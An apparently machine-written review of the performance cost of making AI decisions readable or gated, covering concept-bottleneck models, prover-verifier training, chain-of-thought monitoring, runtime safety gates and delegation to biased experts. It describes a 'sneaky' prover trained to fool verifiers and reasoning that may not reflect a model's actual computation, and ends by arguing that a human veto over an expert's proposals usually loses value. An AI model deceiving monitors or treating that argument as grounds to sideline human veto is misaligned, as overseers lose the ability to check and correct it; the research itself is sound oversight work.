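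The models were small. Most had eight layers, a width of 2,048 and a memory of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and all were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could still perform it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

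The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. This weakness, which test scores alone would not have revealed, also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability.

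A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. Part of this difference comes from hardware. AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and on Nvidia's H100 the circuits that do this are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. A sparse model's scattered nonzero weights make poor use of these circuits. Better software could reduce the difference, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones or reach the frontier of capability.

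Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also spent about a day reading each of three circuits, which they had picked for looking simple.

One way to use the method with less compute is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. In an early test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. Developers might study one worrying behaviour this way, such as deception, without needing the full multiplier in compute. But the opaque model would still make the decisions, and the sparse one would serve only as a guide to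 it.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters and a built-in concept bottleneck. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain the design. A transformer first turns the text so far into a hidden state, h, which is a long list of numbers. An ordinary model would calculate a score for every possible output token directly from h. Steerling-8B instead estimates from h how strongly each of its concepts is present, and builds a new hidden state out of them:

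h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each kᵢ is the strength of one of about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled in advance, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections, and Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents that concept. The uⱼ and Uⱼ are the strengths and lists for about 100,000 concepts that the model formed during training. The residual, ε, is what remains, and was added to the design later.

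The model calculates each score as a weighted sum of the entries in h̄, so the score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts. If w is the list of weights for the token "court", concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · w) to that token's score. For example, if a legal concept has a strength of 0.5 and Kᵢ · w is 2, the concept adds 1 to the score for "court", and a user who sets its strength to zero lowers the score by 1.

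Training such a model takes an enormous number of labels. Guide Labs built an automated system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text, one passage at a time. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so training uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

P = 1 − Π(1 − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's estimate for token t. Three tokens with an estimate of 0.5 each give P = 0.875. Training also discourages the labelled and unlabelled concepts from carrying the same information.

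Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training computation. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8. Guide Labs says Steerling-8B beats models trained with comparable computation. It does beat Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which used about twice as much, but LLaDA 8B, which used a similar amount to those two, scores 61.8.

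Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes from mathematics. It solves 44% of a set of grade-school problems, while they solve 13% and 17%. On the five benchmarks that don't test mathematics, it averages 61.8 and they average about 64. Steerling-8B had an extra stage of training with added code and mathematics, so the comparison reflects training data as well as the performance lost to the bottleneck.

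A fairer test is to train the same model with and without the concept module. The full technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), also titled *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, does this for two types of language model over a thousandfold range of computation. The module made predictions slightly worse, by a gap that did not grow with scale. If an ordinary model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is computation, and the module raises the loss by a constant fraction δ, then the compute multiplier is also constant:

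multiplier = (1 + δ)^(1/b)

Closing a small gap in loss can still take a noticeable amount of computation. With b = 0.05, for example, making up for a 1% higher loss would take about 22% more computation. That is far less than the hundredfold computation that weight-sparse transformers need.

Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves as models grow. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, kept labelled and unlabelled information more separate, based more of each prediction on the concepts, and represented concepts in ways that matched their labels better. The earlier, smaller study by Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection did not change with size, so the evidence for improvement is recent. It also comes from a company that sells the technology, Guide Labs, which introduced a product called Clarity eight days before it announced the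 results. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so outsiders can run their own tests.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the model's internal signals to match human labels. Some safety researchers warn against training a model on the signals people use to inspect it, because those signals may then look right without reflecting what the model does. The post suggests that Steerling-8B could appear interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions.

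The design partly answers this objection, because the concept strengths do affect the output, by amounts that anyone can calculate. According to Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to token scores, and removing the residual changed results only slightly on several benchmarks. But that 84% includes concepts the model formed itself, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one.

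It is harder to tell whether a label describes everything its concept carries. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The calculation of the concept's effect would be perfectly accurate, but the label would still mislead anyone who relied on it. The bird models had the same fault, and standard accuracy scores didn't reveal it. The transformer that sets the concept strengths also remains opaque, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model. The low tax therefore applies only to making the last step readable.

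### Legible output and its tax

People can sometimes check an answer without knowing how it was produced, as when a teacher marks a worked solution line by line without knowing what the student was thinking. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call an output legible if people can tell whether it is correct and are not fooled by similar-looking mistakes.

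The researchers, then at OpenAI, first trained a language model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and repetitive and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less reliable.

Prover-verifier training adds a second, much smaller model as a checker. Each round has two steps:

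1. The verifier, the small model, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover, the large model, receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

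The sneaky solutions then become training material for the next verifier, which gets harder to fool. The helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak verifier can tell apart from convincing fakes. This worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

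Human judges benefited too, although they took no part in the training. By the end, they could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the helpful solutions were correct more often. But the prover was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, which means the legible prover gives twice as many wrong answers.

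Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the same final answer. They used small open models, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier, while the original experiment used models from the GPT-4 family.

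| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions, and reported only that they looked shorter and better organised. It is therefore unknown whether the translated solutions are as legible as those the original method produced. The ordinary method may also have done unusually badly here because, as they point out, its prover could not reason before writing its solution. Using the translator means the system has to write every solution twice. The translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, so the verifier or a person still has to catch the 43% of answers that are wrong.

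### What readable reasoning shows

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A reader can check whether the steps support the answer, but this does not show that the model used them to reach it. Like the explanations attached to opaque models, the steps can all be true and still omit whatever determined the answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that standard training does nothing to make the written reasons match the computation behind the answer. The translated solutions are an extreme case, because the translator writes them after the solver has produced the answer.

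Chains of thought can still give useful evidence about what influenced a model. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, added hints to questions and had a second model read the reasoning for signs of their influence. They multiplied how often the second model detected an influence when there was one by how often it reported none when there was none. A model that was right 80% of the time in both cases would score 0.64, and one that decided by coin toss would score 0.25.

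One study tracked two small models through training that rewarded correct answers. Their monitorability scores often rose early on, although nothing in the training rewarded honest reasoning, but the gains depended heavily on the training material. For one model, adding a final stage of exercises in following instructions raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64. Better task performance did not reliably make the models' reasoning more revealing. Letting the models write longer responses during training could improve their performance but limit the gains in monitorability, which is a possible safety tax on readable reasoning.

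Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains. The models' responses became more predictable, and the models attended more to the question, including any hints, but they did not rely more on their own written reasoning. A monitor may therefore get better at detecting a hint's influence even though the written steps contribute no more to the answer than before. The link between the written steps and the answer is probably stronger on tasks that a model can't do without writing out intermediate steps, and earlier research that Xiong and colleagues cite found reasoning easier to monitor on such tasks.

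## What does it cost when a rule or program decides on what an opaque model proposes?

A designer who cannot make a model readable can still put a gate on its actions, or use the model to produce a program and run only the program. Engineers have measured how much performance both approaches lose in robots, cars, power grids and data centres, where a simulator can usually score the result. In these settings, a well-designed gate tends to lower the score by a few per cent or less, and it can even improve performance by preventing failures that count against the score. Programs match neural networks on many tasks, but on some they earn only about half the reward.

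### The Simplex design

Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that people trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the unproven controller's actions might become dangerous. The monitor switches back once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

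Suppose a neural network drives a car at 10 metres per second towards a parked lorry, and the trusted controller can only brake. If braking slows the car by 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. The monitor can leave the network in charge until the car is slightly more than 12.5 metres from the lorry. People only have to check the braking calculation and don't need to understand the network's plan, which may be to steer around the lorry.

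With brakes twice as strong, the car would need 6.25 metres to stop, and the network could stay in control for longer. An engineer who isn't sure how good the brakes are has to assume the weaker ones, so the monitor will sometimes take over unnecessarily.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) aims to reduce these unnecessary takeovers. A controller's region of attraction is the set of situations from which it is certain to bring the machine back to stable operation. For most machines the exact region is hard to calculate, so engineers use a smaller one that they can prove is safe. Jäger and colleagues calculate many such regions in advance, for different conditions, and the monitor assembles the one that fits current conditions. They also provide several trusted controllers instead of one, because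 each can recover from situations that the others can't. On their path-following robot, the monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the interval between commands, so the delay is a negligible part of the safety tax.

Jäger and colleagues chose a switch over two gentler designs. A safety filter alters each dangerous command as little as possible, but near a safety limit it can flick on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. A blending design mixes the two controllers' commands:

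u = (1 − σ) × u_opaque + σ × u_trusted

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. This makes movement smoother, but mixing two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into it.

### The fallback formula

A simple formula gives the tax of a gate that hands control to a fallback. If p is the share of time the fallback runs, then

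performance = (1 − p) × opaque + p × fallback

If the opaque model scores 100, the fallback scores 70 and the fallback takes over in p = 10% of cases, the combined system scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, a tax of 3%. Engineers can reduce the tax by making takeovers rarer or by improving the fallback. Halving p to 5% raises the combined score to 98.5, as does improving the fallback's score to 85 while p stays at 10%.

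The formula assumes that the opaque model would also have scored 100 during the takeovers. But a good gate takes over when the model is about to fail. If the model would have averaged only 20 then, the system without a gate would score 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The gate therefore adds five points, so the tax is negative.

The formula also assumes that a takeover has no after-effects. If the fallback leaves a robot in an awkward position, the opaque model may also score lower when it gets control back.

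### Measurements on robots and drones

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested the effect of adding a filter to such a model. The share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the share in which the robot completed its task fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. The 1.5-point drop in completed tasks could be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of more than three points. Some of the runs with a completed task also included a collision. The share completed without one rose from 29.4% to 50.4%, so the safety tax is negative if a collision counts as a failure.

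How a filter intervenes matters as much as how often. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested a filter that slows the robot when a person is near but keeps it on its planned path. Real robots succeeded about 80% of the time with or without it. A more conventional filter pushed the robot off its path, often into positions unlike any in its training, and the learned policy struggled to recover. In simulation, the success rate was 51% higher with the path-keeping filter than with the conventional one.

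A badly calibrated gate can constantly override a model's decisions without making anything safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested a filter on a learned policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable, and varied how large a position error the filter had to allow for. At the most cautious setting, the filter treated nearly every action as dangerous and changed up to 100% of the policy's decisions, so p in the formula reached 1. Near-collisions were no less common than without the filter.

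Developers can also train a model with its filter switched on, so that it learns to avoid actions the filter would override. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this for robots playing a touchdown game. However, its filter isn't a legible component, because it relies on a learned estimate of danger and a learned fallback.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield removes dangerous actions from its choices during and after training. To build one, engineers need a model of how actions change the situation and a precise statement of what must not happen.

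*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the method in a small grid world with slippery floors and lava. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. A program uses the model to calculate the risk of every move in every situation, and the shield blocks moves whose risk exceeds a limit, such as 1% or 0.1%. Agents with the shield reached a high reward early in training and rarely touched the lava. An agent without it also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

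A shield can forbid a profitable shortcut beside lava. Whether that counts as a safety tax depends on the baseline, because the best unrestricted agent might take the shortcut while the best agent that respects the risk limit might not. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to avoid any loss relative to the best agent that respects the limit. Its shield adds safety information to the agent's description of its situation, so the permitted moves can depend on how much risk the agent may still take. This always keeps the best safe policy available.

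That guarantee requires a finite number of situations and known rules for how danger arises. A grid world meets both conditions, but a city street does not.

### Rules and learned planners in driving

The longest-running public contest between rules and neural networks in this area uses nuPlan, a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of real traffic. In its closed-loop tests, the planner controls a car for 15 seconds, and each decision affects what happens next. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, comfort and a safe distance from other vehicles. An at-fault collision usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

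The simplest rule-based entry was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s* the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. With δ = 4, a car travelling at half its target speed, with a gap of twice the safety margin, accelerates at about 69% of the maximum. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term alone cancels the acceleration, and the car slows.

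Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues extended this formula into a planner called PDM-Closed in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). The planner generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction. It then picks the path with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

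PDM-Closed scored 92 in traffic that reacted to the car, the old formula scored 77, and the learned planners scored between 50 and 72. The learned planners were much better at predicting where a human driver would go, but in closed-loop tests their small errors accumulated until the car was in a situation they had not learned to handle.

The test favoured the rules in several ways. The simulator gave every planner the exact positions of the other vehicles, so there were no perception errors. PDM-Closed chose its paths with a scoring function that closely resembled the benchmark's own. The simulated traffic also followed the Intelligent Driver Model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may give an unfair advantage to planners built on the same assumptions.

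Learned planners have improved since then. The table uses results from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). Its last column covers interPlan, a set of unusual situations such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians.

| Planner | How it decides | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
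| Diffusion Planner | Neural network | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Neural network | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Neural network | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | Neural network with rule-based post-processing | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Rules choose between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner that learned entirely by self-play in simulation, now scores higher than the 2023 rules, so rules no longer beat every learned planner on this benchmark. But Mosaic has the highest score. In Mosaic, opaque and rule-based planners propose plans and a readable procedure decides.

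At each step, FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed each propose a path. A verifier rejects any path that it expects to cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. Mosaic then scores the remaining paths:

total = safety × progress gate × performance

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a path with a safety factor of zero can never be chosen. Performance is a weighted average in which time to collision has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. A path that scores 1, 0.8 and 0.5 on these gets (7 + 4 + 1) ÷ 14 = 0.86. If the verifier rejects both paths, the car makes an emergency stop. An engineer can trace every choice to a rejection or a score, but nobody can see how FlowDrive* produced its proposal.

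Adding the verifier raised Mosaic's score from 92.8 to 94.2 and cut collisions from 40 to 16 in 1,118 scenarios. Each prevented collision saved most of a scenario's score, far more than a few moments of hard braking took away. The emergency stop ran in 197 of 166,806 time steps, or 0.12%, so according to the fallback formula, even a worthless fallback could have lowered the score by at most 0.12%.

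Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions and judged that ten were unavoidable faults of the benchmark, such as scenarios that start with the car already in a collision. Four came from the verifier's crude forecast of other vehicles and from noisy perception data. Mosaic was slower than FlowDrive* alone, taking 2.0 seconds of computing per scenario instead of 1.7. In four of the 14 types of scenario, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better of its two planners because it sometimes switched to the weaker one.

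Mosaic's advantage in unusual situations is larger but less certain, since interPlan contains only 80 scenarios. In the ten with crashed cars, both planners scored zero on their own, while Mosaic scored 29.8 by switching between them. Its interPlan score of 54 still means that it handles many unusual situations badly.

### Distilling a neural policy into a decision tree

Engineers can distill an opaque neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "Is the ball above the paddle?" that ends in an action. They use the network only to train the tree, which then makes all the decisions.

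Simply copying the teacher's actions works poorly, because a tree that makes one mistake may reach situations the teacher never visited. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Let the teacher play and record its action in each situation.
2. Fit a tree to those examples, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
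3. Let the tree play, and record what the teacher would have done in every situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the rest, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The weights come from the teacher's own estimates. Let V(s) be the total reward the teacher expects from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) the reward it expects if action a comes first and the teacher then continues. The weight is

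weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all available actions. In the video game Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is far away, because any move leaves time to recover. It is high when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

The same quantities give an exact expression for the safety tax of distillation. If π(s) is the tree's action in situation s, the total reward lost is

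tax = Σ E[V(s) − Q(s, π(s))]

The sum covers every step of a game, and the average E is over the situations that the tree itself reaches. A tree can therefore disagree with its teacher often and lose nothing, if the disagreements are harmless. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions together) for a perfect score at Pong, while an algorithm that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

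A tree is also much easier to check by computer. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified Pong perfectly into a tree of 31 nodes, which also played perfectly in its trial games. They then used a verification program and found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one question at the top of the tree to handle that case, and the program proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

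More recent results vary widely. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks for ten standard control tasks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points). On most tasks the trees lost little or no performance. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that reroutes power in a simulated grid to prevent overloads.

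| Task | Study | Size of tree | Teacher's reward | Tree's reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | None |
| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | None |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 | −4% |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 | −44% |
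| Walking robot | Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 | −54% |
| Lunar lander | Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 | +56% |
| Power grid | Dmitruka and Freivalds | 100 leaves | 4,530 | 5,584 | +23% |

The two half-cheetah results show how much the baseline matters. The 2018 tree earned only 4% less reward than its teacher, but that teacher was weak by later standards. The 2026 tree had about a fifth as many leaves and earned more reward than either the 2018 tree or its teacher. It fell 44% short of its own teacher because that teacher was twice as good as the 2018 one. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different versions of the task. Running is also hard for a tree, which has to approximate smoothly changing forces with many fixed steps.

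The gains need similar caution. In the power-grid tests, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, and the teacher did so in 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that they had only partly trained the teacher, which still chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always took the same action in the same situation. They had also built the tree's training examples from moments when the grid was under stress, so its training concentrated on the decisions that mattered. A fully trained teacher might have closed the gap. In one trial that counted as a complete success, the tree also briefly let a line run at more than 120% of its limit.

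The task was simple enough for a short program. The teacher could choose among 219 actions, but two dominated its decisions under stress. A tree can match its teacher's performance when good behaviour comes down to a few recurring choices, as in balancing a pole. Heating may be another such task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), small trees came close to the neural teacher's performance as their number of questions rose from 3 to 31.

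### Choosing terms for additive models

An opaque model can also help build a readable model without supplying that model's answers. The explainable boosting machine's usual search for useful combinations of inputs is limited to pairs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead use a tabular foundation model to find useful combinations.

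The TabDistill method first gives the dataset to the foundation model TabPFN-2. An explanation program then hides different combinations of inputs for each row and measures how the predictions change, to find which inputs matter jointly. TabDistill counts how often each combination appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to the explainable boosting machine, which learns their effects from the data in the ordinary way. The foundation model has no part in later predictions.

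Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small datasets, ranking nine ways of choosing combinations from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). On regression, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for the usual procedure. On classification, the average ranks were 3.1 and 3.8. By AUC, however, the usual procedure did slightly better with five or six combinations.

They also compared six kinds of model on one collection of regression datasets. The explainable boosting machine with TabDistill's combinations had an average rank of 2.3, which was better than XGBoost's opaque boosted trees (3.3) but worse than TabPFN (1.6). The ranks don't show how large the differences in error were. The comparison also left out the ordinary explainable boosting machine, so we can't tell from it how much of the tax TabDistill removed.

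TabDistill can choose combinations of three inputs, which the usual procedure can't. In data on used Fiat 500s, it found a combined effect of longitude, latitude and model type: location affected prices differently for sport and non-sport models. Combinations like this may improve accuracy, but a person can't read them from a single heat map.

### AlphaEvolve's scheduling heuristic

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign each computing job to a machine. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call this idle capacity stranded. Choosing a better machine for each job leaves less capacity stranded, so the same hardware can do more work.

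*Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) proposed training a neural scheduler and then distilling it into a decision tree. Google DeepMind left out the neural scheduler and had language models search for a readable rule directly, using the system described in its white paper *AlphaEvolve*. Language models propose changes to a program, automated tests run and score each new version, and a database stores the results. The system then gives the language models promising versions to change further.

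In this case the search began with the rule that Borg was already using. A simulator scored each new version on historical records of jobs and machines. The winning rule takes seven lines of code. Let c be the job's processor needs divided by the machine's free processors, and m the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is

score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

and the highest score wins. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125, and scores about −4.9. The rule prefers the first machine. On the second, the job would take half of the free processors but only an eighth of the free memory, and much of that memory might end up stranded.

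An engineer can work out the rule's general behaviour from the formula. The last two terms are smallest when the job would use equal shares of processors and memory, and the first two favour machines with plenty of room. Borg has already removed unsuitable machines from the list, so a poor score would waste capacity but not make a job fail for lack of memory.

The new rule beat the old one on recent data not used in the search, so Google introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements there confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

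Google DeepMind says it preferred this approach over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. By that account, the safety tax was negative. But the white paper gives no figures for the reinforcement-learning alternative, and the 0.7% gain is over Borg's previous rule, which people could presumably also read.

Scheduling also suits this method unusually well because the rule needs only four numbers, the aim is easy to measure, and a simulator can test thousands of candidate rules without risk. Google has since used AlphaEvolve on similar problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a revised rule for reorganising stored data in the company's Spanner database cut unnecessary writes by 20%.

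### When a program is too long to read

AlphaEvolve can also rewrite entire codebases, and a program of that size may be no easier to understand than a neural network. Decision trees have the same problem. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) produced trees with about 1,800 questions for each agent, or 4,200 in a deeper version. No path through the smaller tree has more than 15 questions, but nobody could grasp the whole tree, as with the 427 pneumonia rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same objection to the large trees that VIPER grows.

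Researchers measure both the length of a program and the number of checks behind a typical decision. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two systems that play Seaquest, a submarine game. One uses 16 rules to choose every movement and makes about 24 checks per decision. The other has two to four rules and makes about three checks, because its rules choose between skills that neural networks carry out. The shorter program is easier to read partly because it leaves the choice of individual movements to those networks.

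Shrinking a tree can lower its reward considerably. On a version of the lunar-lander task with continuous thrust, Ringer and Tokic's full tree of 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the teacher's reward. It earned 62% when pruned to 126 leaves and 78% with 32 leaves. Both small trees did worse than the full one, but rewards varied too much between runs to reliably rank the two.

A computer may be able to prove that a decision tree has a particular property even if the tree is too long for people to read. However, the proof covers only the properties someone thought to check. Bastani and colleagues used a simplified model of the physics to prove that one of their pole-balancing trees keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. Another tree earned a perfect reward for keeping the pole up, but it never settled at its target position, so it was not stable. The reward had not required stability, and the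 neural network the tree came from had the same fault.

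## What is lost when a person decides on an opaque model's advice?

Some decisions can't be expressed as a program that people can read or a property that a computer can prove. Hospitals and courts usually have a person make such decisions with advice from a model. The person may know things the model doesn't, and can reject advice that looks wrong. But people also reject good advice and accept bad advice, and they take time to decide which to follow. In experiments where the AI outperforms people working alone, people who receive its advice still do worse on average than the AI does by itself.

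Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a manager has the power to decide and an expert knows more but wants something slightly different. Economic models of this problem give a first estimate of what the manager loses by keeping the decision.

### Advice from a biased expert

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who observes the facts and sends a message to a decider, who then acts. The message costs nothing to send, and the decider can't check it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a simple version. The best action is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the expert sees it. If the decider takes action a, then

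decider's loss = (a − θ)²

expert's loss = (a − θ − b)²

where b is the expert's bias. With b = 0.1, an expert who sees that the best dose of a drug is 0.4 would like the patient to get 0.5.

A decider who delegates always gets θ + b and loses b², while one who hears nothing does best by choosing 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average.

A decider who takes advice can't trust precise reports, because the expert would add 0.1 to each one if the decider believed them. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert can credibly send only coarse messages, each of which places θ somewhere within an interval. With b = 0.1, there can be at most two messages: "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The decider responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two actions, and so gains nothing by exaggerating.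 *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the decider's average loss in this case as 37/1200, or about 0.031.

With N messages the decider's average loss is

loss = 1 ÷ (12N²) + b²(N² − 1) ÷ 3

The first term is the loss from coarse messages, and the second arises because bias makes the intervals unequal. N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Once b passes 0.25, the expert can't tell the decider anything believable.

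| Decider's average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate to the expert | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Decide on the expert's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Decide without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegate, but cap the action at 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.054 |

At b = 0.1, keeping the decision triples the loss compared with delegating it. Deciding on advice never beats delegating in this version of the model, because with two or more messages the second term of the formula alone is at least b². The decider gains by keeping the decision only when b is above about 0.29, for example at b = 0.3, and must then decide without useful advice.

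In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a decider should generally delegate to a better-informed expert unless their aims differ a lot relative to how uncertain the decider is. Keeping a veto usually makes the decider worse off than delegating fully, except when the conflict is extreme. An expert who expects a veto has reason to propose whatever the decider will accept. This matters for AI because a button that lets a person reject a model's proposal is a veto.

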